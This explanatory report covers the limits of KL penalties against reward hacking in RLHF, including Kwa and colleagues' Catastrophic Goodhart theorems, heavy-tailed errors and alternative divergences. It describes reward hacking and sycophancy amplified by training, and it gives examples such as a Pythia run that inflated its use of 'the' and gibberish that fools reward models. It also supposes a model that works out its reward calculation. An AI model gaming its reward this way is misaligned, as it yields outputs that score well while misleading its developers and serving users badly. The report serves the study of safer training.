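# Limits of KL regularization against reward hacking: heavy-tailed reward errors and occupancy-measure penalties

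## How a KL penalty is meant to limit errors in the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using human judgments of their answers. Developers fit a separate reward model to those judgments, then train the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model only approximates what the developers want, training can produce answers that score well but serve people badly, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. In 2024, two groups questioned how well this penalty protects against reward hacking. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it fails against one class of reward errors. Laidlaw, Singhal and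 Dragan argued for a different divergence, applied to the situations a model gets into as well as to its choices.

### The learned reward and its errors

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training starts from a base policy π0 and produces a new policy π.

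In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a plain version of the procedure to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers saw two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. The researchers trained a reward model so that the difference between the two summaries' scores matched the log odds of a labeler preferring the first. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that its finished summaries scored higher.

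A reward model's scores are bound to be wrong in places. Stiennon and colleagues had about 65,000 comparisons, drawn from a fairly narrow range of summaries, and their larger reward model still favored longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the better version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark. Several of the newer ones, whose training data had been curated to remove the preference for long answers, had overcorrected and marked down correct answers for being wordy. All five favored confident wrong answers over hesitant wrong ones.

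Other errors come from the labelers, and collecting more data from the same people doesn't remove them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a model trained to summarize news articles copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Labelers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 84% of comparisons, possibly because copying is quick to check for. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes a similar problem with flattery. If labelers favor answers that agree with the user, a reward fitted to their choices will score those answers higher.

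Write V for the true utility of a response, meaning what the designers want, and U for the proxy reward that training maximizes. The error X is whatever separates them:

U = V + X

The equation doesn't restrict X, which may be large or small and may well depend on V. Training acts only on U, and a response can have a high U because either V or X is high. The more strongly training optimizes U, the more the outcome depends on which of V and X can take larger values. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Marilyn Strathern worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

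Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarization policies against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties and had labelers judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, quality fell while the predicted quality kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

### The penalized objective

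Ziegler and colleagues borrowed the KL penalty from earlier work on dialogue models and made it part of RLHF. Training maximizes

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π0)

where the average of U is over responses from π, and KL(π‖π0) is the average, also over responses from π, of log(π/π0). The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes fixed β and sometimes let it float, raising it whenever the divergence ran above a target and lowering it when the divergence ran below. Their targets were 6 nats for one writing task and 10 for another (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms).

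If one ignores the limits of any particular network and optimizes over all policies, the problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a response, and Z is the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving the formula for U gives U = β·log(π*/π0) + β·log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. This derivation requires Z to be finite, which is an important condition.

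Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and exp(U/β) as the evidence. They argue that the penalty would be needed even with a perfect reward, because without it the best policy gives the single highest-scoring response every time.

Suppose a user presents a mistaken calculation and asks whether it is right. The base policy corrects the mistake 99% of the time and agrees with it 1% of the time. Correcting has a true utility of 1 and agreeing has a true utility of 0. The reward model scores the correction accurately, at U = 1, but it scores agreement at U = 3, an error of X = 3, because its training data came from people who liked agreement. The KL-regularized solution multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(2/β), where 2 is the gap in scores.

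| β | Agreeing answers | Mean proxy reward | Mean true utility | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1% | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 6.9% | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 1.71 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 96.8% | 2.94 | 0.03 | 4.32 |

A strong penalty keeps the damage small by limiting how far training follows the reward. But no value of β makes training helpful here, because the reward ranks the worse answer above the better one and the penalty contains no information that could correct this.

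Shapira and colleagues proved that training to this optimum makes a trait such as agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(U/β) is higher among base-policy responses with the trait than among those without it. Because an average of exponentials is very sensitive to its largest values, agreeing answers could score lower than corrections on average and still become more common if a few of them score extremely high.

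### What the penalty is supposed to buy

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the base policy, where the reward model should be most accurate because it learned from text written by the base policy or something close to it. Ziegler and colleagues describe the penalty as keeping the policy within the range where the reward "is valid", and Stiennon and colleagues give much the same reason. Both groups also wanted the penalty to keep the output varied, so its popularity is not in itself evidence that it limits reward errors.

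Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call a divergence budget the "consensus recipe" against over-optimization and ask how large it should be. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward grows like the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the KL budget in nats and M is the number of comparisons used to learn the reward. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, whose natural logarithm is about 12.6. This suggests a budget of about a dozen nats, or less if comparisons on one prompt give little information about another. The law closely fitted their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges. But the derivation depends heavily on the assumption that true rewards follow a normal distribution.

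*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and varied the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. That is still useful, because somebody has to decide when to stop.

A small KL divergence means that two policies are similar on average, but some of the new policy's responses may still be unlike the reward model's training data. A policy could behave like the base policy 99 times in 100 and on the hundredth write something the base policy would almost never write. Whether the penalty discourages this depends on how much it increases for rare departures.

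### Three prices for one departure

Take the density ratio π(y)/π0(y), which is how many times likelier a response has become. Three common measures of distance treat it differently:

- KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio, over responses from the new policy.
- Chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio itself over those responses, minus one.
- The maximum density ratio is the largest value the ratio takes on any response.

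Suppose the new policy gives one particular response 1% of the time and scales down the probabilities of all other responses in proportion. The KL penalty then depends on how rare that response was under the original policy.

| Probability under the base policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.98 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0.082 | 100 | 10,000 |
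| 1 in a billion | 0.151 | 100,000 | 10 million |

From the top row to the bottom, the response becomes 100,000 times rarer under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence rises by about that factor, while the KL divergence roughly quadruples to 0.151 nats, which is small compared with the 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. A cap on the maximum ratio is the most direct of the three limits. Under a cap of 100, a response that the base policy gives once in a billion times can become no more common than once in ten million.

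*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) relates KL, chi-squared and the maximum ratio through the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that never decrease as their order increases. KL is the divergence of order one, the logarithm of one plus chi-squared is the divergence of order two, and the logarithm of the maximum ratio is the limit as the order goes to infinity. A bound on chi-squared therefore implies a bound on KL, but the converse does not hold.

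The choice of divergence also changes how much training favors high-scoring responses. Under KL, the best policy multiplies each response's base probability by an exponential of its reward, so doubling an increase in reward squares the factor gained from it. Zhang and colleagues show that under a chi-squared limit, the multiplier is proportional to the amount by which the reward exceeds some threshold, so doubling that amount doubles the multiplier. Responses below the threshold get probability zero.

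### Heavy and light tails

How much a cheap price for rare responses matters depends on what the rare responses offer. If the largest errors are both rare and modest in size, a policy gains little by seeking them out. The relevant property is the upper tail of the error, that is, the probability P(X > x) that a response from the base policy has an error greater than x. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if

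e^(tx)·P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, however slow the decay, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal (Gaussian) and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed. The table compares a standard normal with a power law in which P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. The power law has a slightly smaller standard deviation, 0.87 compared with 1.

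| Error greater than | Normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 3 in 10 million | 0.008 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.001 |
| 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 0.000125 |

An error of 20 or more occurs about once in 8,000 responses under the power law and practically never under the normal distribution. With t = 1 in the definition, the product for the power law is 1.2 at x = 5, 22 at x = 10 and about 61,000 at x = 20, and it keeps growing. For the normal distribution, it is already close to zero at x = 10.

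The exponential is the right benchmark because of an inequality that Aouad and colleagues use to bound rewards and that works equally well for errors. For every t > 0,

E[X] ≤ (KL(π‖π0) + log E0[e^(tX)]) / t

where the average on the left is under the new policy and E0 is the average under the base policy. If the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, choosing the best t gives a ceiling of σ√(2K) on the average error that any policy within K nats can collect. At 10 nats that is about 4.5 standard deviations, and at 0.1 nats less than half of one. This is the hope behind the penalty in exact form: stay close and the error stays small. If X is heavy-tailed, however, E0[e^(tX)] is infinite for every t, and the inequality gives no ceiling at all. The same thing happens to Z when U itself is heavy-tailed, so that the exponential solution no longer exists for any β.

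A KL penalty may still limit errors in the reward when the bound does not apply, so one question is which errors it can limit. Kwa and colleagues proved a theorem that answers this for heavy-tailed errors. The other question is what the penalty should compare. The discussion above treats a response as a single choice, but a policy that acts over many steps can differ slightly from the base policy at each step and still reach states the base policy never reaches. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore proposed comparing the states and actions that the two policies visit.

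## The proof that a KL penalty fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are bad policies that earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. These policies behave like the base policy almost all the time, but on very rare occasions give a response with an enormous proxy reward.

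### Theorem 1: a high mean at almost no divergence

The first theorem is about distributions of a single number. Let Q be a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Then for any M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P‖Q) below ε.

The proof constructs P from Q. Shift the numbers so that Q has mean zero, and choose a constant c above M and a threshold t above c. Let q be the probability that a draw from Q exceeds t. Then scale up the part of Q above t until its total probability is c/t, and scale down the rest so that the total probability is still 1. Within each part, the relative probabilities stay the same.

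This shifts a probability of c/t − q from below the threshold to above it, so

mean of P = (c/t − q) · (E[X | X > t] − E[X | X ≤ t])

with both averages under Q. The average above t is more than t. The average below t is at most zero, because the overall average is zero. The mean of P is therefore greater than c − tq once c/t exceeds q. For any distribution with a finite mean, tq shrinks to zero as t grows, so the mean of P eventually passes M.

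The density ratio takes only two values, one on each side of the threshold, which makes the divergence easy to write down:

KL(P‖Q) = (c/t)·log((c/t)/q) + (1 − c/t)·log((1 − c/t)/(1 − q))

The second term goes to zero because both of its probabilities go to one. The first is at most (c/t)·log(1/q), since c/t is below one. By the definition of a heavy tail, for every a > 0, q is eventually larger than e^(−at), so log(1/q) is eventually smaller than at and the first term is smaller than ca. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the first term also goes to zero, and so does the divergence.

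The last step fails when the tail is light. If q = e^(−t), as for an exponential distribution, the first term approaches c, so each extra unit of mean requires one nat of KL divergence however high the threshold. For a normal distribution, log(1/q) grows like t²/2, so the required divergence rises with the threshold.

Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) had already shown a version of this in research on financial risk. Their paper, *What's in a ball?*, proves that even a tiny KL ball around a heavy-tailed model contains models with no finite mean. They considered this too pessimistic for a risk manager, who has little reason to expect the worst model in the ball to be the true one. The result is more relevant to RLHF, because training searches the ball for high rewards.

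### Two power laws

Kwa and colleagues illustrated their construction with a Student t-distribution. The table applies the same construction to two simpler power laws with c = 10. Its figures and the other worked numbers below are this report's own calculations.

| Base tail P(X > x) | Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, base and new | Mean error, base and new | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Maximum ratio |
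|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ | 1,000 | 1 in a billion; 1 in 100 | 1.5; 16.5 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1/x³ | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸; 1 in 100,000 | 1.5; 16.5 | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10 trillion |
| 1/x^1.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 32,000; 1 in 100 | 3; 33 | 0.05 | 3.1 | 316 |
| 1/x^1.5 | 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion; 1 in 100,000 | 3; 33 | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 10,000 |

In the first row, errors above 1,000 average 1,500. Giving them a 1% chance adds 15 to the mean, and the other 99% of responses contribute about 1.5. The first term of the KL divergence is 0.01 × log(10 million), or 0.16, and the second term reduces the total to 0.15. In the second row, the extreme responses are a thousand times rarer and their errors are a thousand times larger, so the mean is the same, but the KL divergence is more than 500 times smaller.

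### Theorem 3: from scores to language models

A language model affects its scores only through the tokens it chooses, so the proof needs a policy that produces the required distribution of scores. Theorem 3 gives one for settings where each action leads to only one possible next state and the total reward depends only on the final state. Text generation meets both conditions, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the reward model scores the finished text.

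The proof first reweights whole responses, multiplying the base probability of each by one factor if its score is above t and by another if it is below, so that the scores follow the distribution P from Theorem 1. (The paper's appendix misprints the upper factor, which should divide by the probability of scoring above t.) Responses with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and base distributions of responses equals the KL divergence between their distributions of scores.

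This distribution defines a policy that, after any partial text, picks each next token with the probability that it comes next among responses beginning with that text. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the response's original probability. The divergence between the distributions of responses is the sum of the expected token-by-token divergences, so a penalty on the policy's token choices is no larger than that divergence and also goes to zero.

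The argument depends on the policy controlling its outcomes. In a stochastic environment, a high reward may come from chance events that the policy cannot control.

### What happens to true utility

Theorem 2 shows that if the true utility V is light-tailed under the base policy, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average of V, and any gain in V goes to zero as the KL divergence does. This follows from the exponential inequality at the end of the previous section, applied to V instead of X. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the policy in the first row of the table can gain at most 0.55 in true utility, and the one in the second row at most 0.024.

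Corollary 1 combines the two theorems. If the true utility V is light-tailed but the error X makes the proxy reward U heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence from the base policy goes to zero and their true utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. This result, called catastrophic Goodhart, doesn't require X and V to be independent. If V is also heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence restricts neither X nor V, and V could even fall without limit.

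*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) independently reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, based on the correlation between a goal and its measure. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful, and proves that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which law applies. Corollary 1 proves that the extra reward is useless but does not rule out harm.

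### An objective with no maximum

Under these conditions, the penalized objective E[U] − β·KL has no maximum for any β, because some policies make the first term arbitrarily large while keeping the second negligible. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the least upper bound of the objective as β·log Z, which leads to the same conclusion because the normalizing constant Z is infinite here. A model with a length limit can write only finitely many responses, so its reward has a largest value and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

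An objective without a maximum doesn't determine where training ends up. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow, in which case true utility might grow too. They identify one objective that does force the bad outcome, which is a bounded function of the average reward, with a KL penalty subtracted. Every near-optimal policy for that objective must have almost no KL divergence, and so almost no gain in utility. If developers instead hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, Kwa and colleagues expect little gain in utility but do not prove it. They reason that a policy can use its fixed amount of divergence for better answers or for hacking, and once the hacked rewards are huge, it gains more reward by giving up some quality to make them larger.

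A reader of the companion post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that a policy would have to sample the extreme responses during training to learn them, and that their scores would be easy to spot as outliers. This objection is serious for current methods, since the base policy in the first row of the table writes such a response once in a billion attempts. The reply in the comments was that the criticism is fair, but that future training methods might produce high-reward behavior not seen during training.

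### Which divergences contain which tails

In the table, the chi-squared divergence for the 1/x³ tail rises with the threshold, unlike the KL divergence, so a chi-squared penalty would discourage the policies that a KL penalty fails to discourage. A short calculation shows that this holds for every policy, including ones built differently from those in the table.

Write w for the density ratio, and μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of X under the base policy. Since w averages to one under the base policy,

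E[X] − μ = E0[(w − 1)(X − μ)] ≤ √(chi-squared) · σ

The last step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, using the fact that the base-policy average of (w − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a closely related version. With the 1/x³ tail, σ² is 0.75, so any policy that raises the mean error by 15 must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. A chi-squared penalty with coefficient β also restores an upper bound on the objective, because E[X] − β·chi-squared is at most μ + σ²/(4β).

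If the variance is infinite, the inequality does not limit the mean error. The 1/x^1.5 tail has a finite mean but infinite variance, and in the last row of the table a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1 raises the mean error from 3 to 33. At higher thresholds, the divergence needed for the same increase approaches zero. According to *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021), the worst distribution within a chi-squared limit has half the tail exponent of the original. An exponent of 3 becomes 1.5, so the mean stays finite, but an exponent of 1.5 becomes 0.75, which makes the mean infinite.

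Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, shows that limiting the Rényi divergence of order α bounds the expected error whenever the error has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). Order two requires a finite variance, while infinite order requires only a finite mean. For the error with the 1/x^1.5 tail, the order must be above 3.

| Limit on | Condition on the error | Normal | Log-normal | 1/x³ | 1/x^1.5 |
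|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Some finite exponential moment | Contained | Not contained | Not contained | Not contained |
| Chi-squared | Finite variance | Contained | Contained | Contained | Not contained |
| Maximum ratio | Finite mean | Contained | Contained | Contained | Contained |

Zhang and colleagues proved an explicit upper bound on the average proxy reward when Rényi divergence is limited, for tails no heavier than e^(−x^θ) up to scale. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the sign. This changed the tail but not the ranking of responses. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results. Its scores rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but mostly rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Every run used the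 same β, though, and a higher-order divergence is never smaller than a lower-order one for the same policy, so some of this stability may come from a stronger penalty.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prefer chi-squared divergence to KL for a related reason. Developers can estimate a reward model's squared error on the base policy's responses, and the chi-squared divergence limits how much worse the error can get on a new policy's responses. A small KL divergence does not guarantee such a limit. Kwa and colleagues add that KL has the same weakness when it compares the states that policies visit, so the choice of divergence also matters for Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's proposal.

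### Density-ratio caps and quantilizers

If errors are never negative, capping the density ratio at C lets their average grow by at most a factor of C, which is why a finite mean is enough. Kruse and colleagues describe the worst case under such a cap, which puts all the probability on the top 1/C of the base distribution. With a cap of 100, the mean error can reach about 7 for the 1/x³ tail and about 65 for the 1/x^1.5 tail.

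Jessica Taylor had proposed this kind of policy as a safer way to optimize. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes her "quantilizer", which ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent of a base distribution. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% has an expected cost at most 100 times that of the base distribution, whatever the costs are, and no strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. But if the base distribution carries a small chance of disaster, 100 times that chance may be unacceptable. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A cap on each separate choice compounds, so a policy that doubles the probability of its choice at each of 20 steps makes the whole sequence about a million times more likely.

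Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so no response can become more than n times as likely as it was under that policy.

### Theorem 4: light-tailed, independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also proved a favorable result. If X and V are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, then the true utility of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero and the weaker penalty allows more optimization.

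The formal statement omits a condition given elsewhere in the paper, that X and V must be independent. Without it the theorem is false. For example, if V is normal and X = −2V, then U = −V, and training drives true utility down. The optimal policy multiplies base probabilities by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). When X and V are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so V has the same distribution as it would if the reward had no error.

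Take independent normal variables with mean zero, a variance of 1 for V and 4 for X, and β = 0.5. The optimum raises the mean of each by its variance divided by β:

- True utility rises to 2.
- The error rises to 8, so the proxy reward is 10.
- The KL divergence is 10 nats.

Four-fifths of the apparent gain is error, and the other fifth is a real gain in true utility. With a perfect reward, the same 10 nats would have raised true utility to about 4.5, so true utility still rises despite the error, but by less than half as much.

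The theorem also needs a slightly stronger condition than light tails. If errors have the tail e^(−x), then E0[e^(X/β)] is infinite whenever β is 1 or less, so no optimal policy exists. The limit as β goes to zero is defined only if the upper tails shrink faster than every exponential. Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and the authors say real reward models seem to violate it.

### Bounded rewards

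Besides capping ratios, the companion post suggests making the reward bounded. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a policy within K nats of the base policy can raise its average score by at most √(K/2), so 0.0003 nats allows an increase of at most about 0.012.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a practical version, which subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the new response and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a labeler would prefer the new response. A lead of 5 points gives 0.993, so a lead of 1,000 points adds only 0.007.

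The bound has to be tight to help much. Clipping the 1/x³ errors at 10,000 would lower the mean in the table's first row only from 16.5 to 16.4. A bound also doesn't correct a reward that ranks answers wrongly, as in the earlier example of a model that agrees with a mistaken calculation, where the scores were just 1 and 3.

In some tasks, the large reward values are accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose reward should be its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping the reward discards the size of the agent's biggest gains and losses. Suppose developers clip daily profit at a million dollars either way. A strategy that makes $100,000 on each of 99 days and loses $50 million on the hundredth would appear to earn an average of $89,000 a day, when it actually loses an average of $401,000 a day.

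## Whether the conditions for catastrophic Goodhart hold in practice

The reward models that researchers have tested mostly look light-tailed, so catastrophic Goodhart in the theorem's sense is probably not how today's language models fail. But light tails guarantee a good outcome only if the errors are also independent of true utility, and real errors probably aren't. The KL penalty also has a weakness that doesn't depend on tails, because the base policy only imitates people.

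### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts from the chat model Llama 2 7B. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense. They give more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than a random token generator.

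A sample of 16,000 can reveal a power law that starts among common responses. If errors had the 1/x³ tail used earlier, the largest of 16,000 would typically be about 25, compared with about 4 for a standard normal distribution. But the sample provides almost no evidence about responses much rarer than 1 in 16,000, and the policies in the proof can exploit responses that the base policy gives once in a billion attempts.

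To look further out, Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama's log-probability for it was −1,339.70, or about 10 nats for each of its 133 tokens. A policy that writes this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a KL divergence of

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

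and gains 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.026 in reward. (The paper prints both plus signs as minus signs, but its totals are right.) This is a terrible bargain. If scores are roughly normal, a policy could spend the same 13.35 nats on giving only the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses, which would raise the average score by nearly five standard deviations.

A real model's reward can be heavy-tailed only in effect, so what matters in practice is how much reward a policy can gain from rare texts per nat of KL divergence. In the earlier table of power laws, the first policy gained 15 points for 0.15 nats, or 100 points per nat, and the second gained about 50,000 points per nat. The Starling text yields 0.002 points per nat. This figure may understate the possible gain from hacking, since a policy could favor all high-scoring texts at once, and together they are more likely than any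 single one. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments without a KL penalty and found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored at 33.6 and 43.8 on average. GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 and random tokens scored −3.4. These errors are large, but how much they matter for the theorem depends on how likely a base policy is to write such text. If the gibberish is as improbable as the Starling text, the higher average's 26-point gain over GPT-5 is only about 0.02 points per nat.

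Zhang, Li and colleagues say that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they had to make their rewards heavy-tailed artificially. They also trained a policy to exploit an unmodified reward model. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the policy's rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's, and scores from a second reward model rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the tail stayed closer to normal and the second model's scores leveled off. Optimization can therefore make the tail of a policy's rewards heavier. However, the theorem concerns the tail under the base policy, and a tail can be heavier than normal and still count as light.

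The error can also be heavy-tailed when the proxy reward is light-tailed, if a heavy tail in true utility cancels it out. Kwa and colleagues don't expect this to happen in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take the possibility more seriously, though they call their discussion speculative. If a few outputs are disastrous and the proxy rates them as ordinary, the error has a heavy upper tail that mirrors the heavy lower tail of true utility. Training doesn't particularly favor such outputs, because they don't score higher than others, but a KL limit doesn't rule them out either.

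### Rewards and KL terms in current training

Much current training avoids the problem by using rewards that cannot be heavy-tailed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a shift from learned preference rewards to verifiable ones, where a fixed function checks the answer. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers used no neural reward model for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from January 2025, because they found that neural reward models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1.

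Tasks without a checkable answer still need a judge, but the judge's scores are often bounded. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a language model to grade research reports from 0 to 4 on each criterion in a list, then rescales the grades to between 0 and 1. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in the training and data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, although developers often document these practices only in part.

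Recent work treats the KL penalty as optional. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows other recent papers in setting the penalty coefficient β to zero, with rewards between 0 and 1. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model together exceeded the available GPU memory. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses β = 0.001 on verifiable tasks and no penalty in its main runs on other tasks. With rewards from 0 to 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.001 multiplies the reference model's odds of a top-scoring response over a zero-scoring one by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty hardly restrains it.

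Some researchers still use the KL penalty for its original purpose, as in *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting peer review that sets the coefficient to 0.1 "to prevent over-optimization". Others need a KL term to keep training stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), training with sparse rewards collapsed without one, but that term measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest training data, not from the initial model.

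A checker that gives bounded rewards can still accept wrong answers, and training with little or no KL penalty relies almost entirely on the checker being right.

### Whether training would find the bad policies

The theorem proves only that bad policies exist. The objection in the companion post's comments was that training would have to sample the extreme responses first, and that developers would notice them.

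This kind of hacking requires a larger KL divergence when sampling is limited. If a run samples a million responses from a base policy with 1/x³ errors, typically about one response will have an error above 100. Raising the chance of such errors to 10% adds about 15 to the mean error, as in the earlier table, but requires a KL divergence of 1.06 nats instead of 0.15. That is still well below Ziegler and colleagues' targets.

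Training also keeps sampling from the policy as it changes, so one exploit can lead to a larger one. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this with Pythia 1B. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often a response used the word "the". Midway through training, the responses were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they used it a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The run adjusted β to hold the KL divergence near a target, so it gives some support to Kwa and colleagues' argument that a fixed KL target won't preserve quality.

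But this model's misbehavior was obvious, whereas the policies in the proof behave normally almost all the time. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that heavy-tailed rewards encourage ordinary reward hacking than that training finds policies with almost no KL divergence. A score of a billion would also be easy to notice, and according to the paper, clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

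The objection therefore mostly holds for current methods, provided that someone checks the scores. The reply was about future methods. For example, a model might learn to pursue reward in general, work out how its reward is calculated, and give an extreme response that it never gave in training. This scenario is much more speculative than the theorem.

### When errors depend on true utility

Kwa and colleagues use a second model of optimization to show why independence matters. Suppose developers sample from the base policy and keep only responses whose proxy reward U is at least a threshold t. At a threshold of 10, a response with true utility V = 1 passes if its error is at least 9, while one with V = 0 needs at least 10. If errors are independent of V and follow a standard normal distribution, the first response is about 15,000 times as likely to pass. With the 1/x³ tail, it is only 1.37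 times as likely, and 1.03 times at a threshold of 100.

Theorems 5 and 6 turn this into limits as t grows, both assuming that X and V are independent and that V has a finite mean:

- Theorem 5 says that the average V of the surviving responses returns to the base policy's average. The error must be subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them is responsible for nearly all of it. The tail of V must also be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t.
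- Theorem 6 says that the average V goes to infinity if V has no upper limit and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

The paper also reports simulations of best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536. With normal errors, V kept rising. With log-normal or Student t errors, V rose at first, but in five of six combinations it started to decline at an n of about 100 to 1,000, which is a KL divergence of only 3.6 to 5.9 nats.

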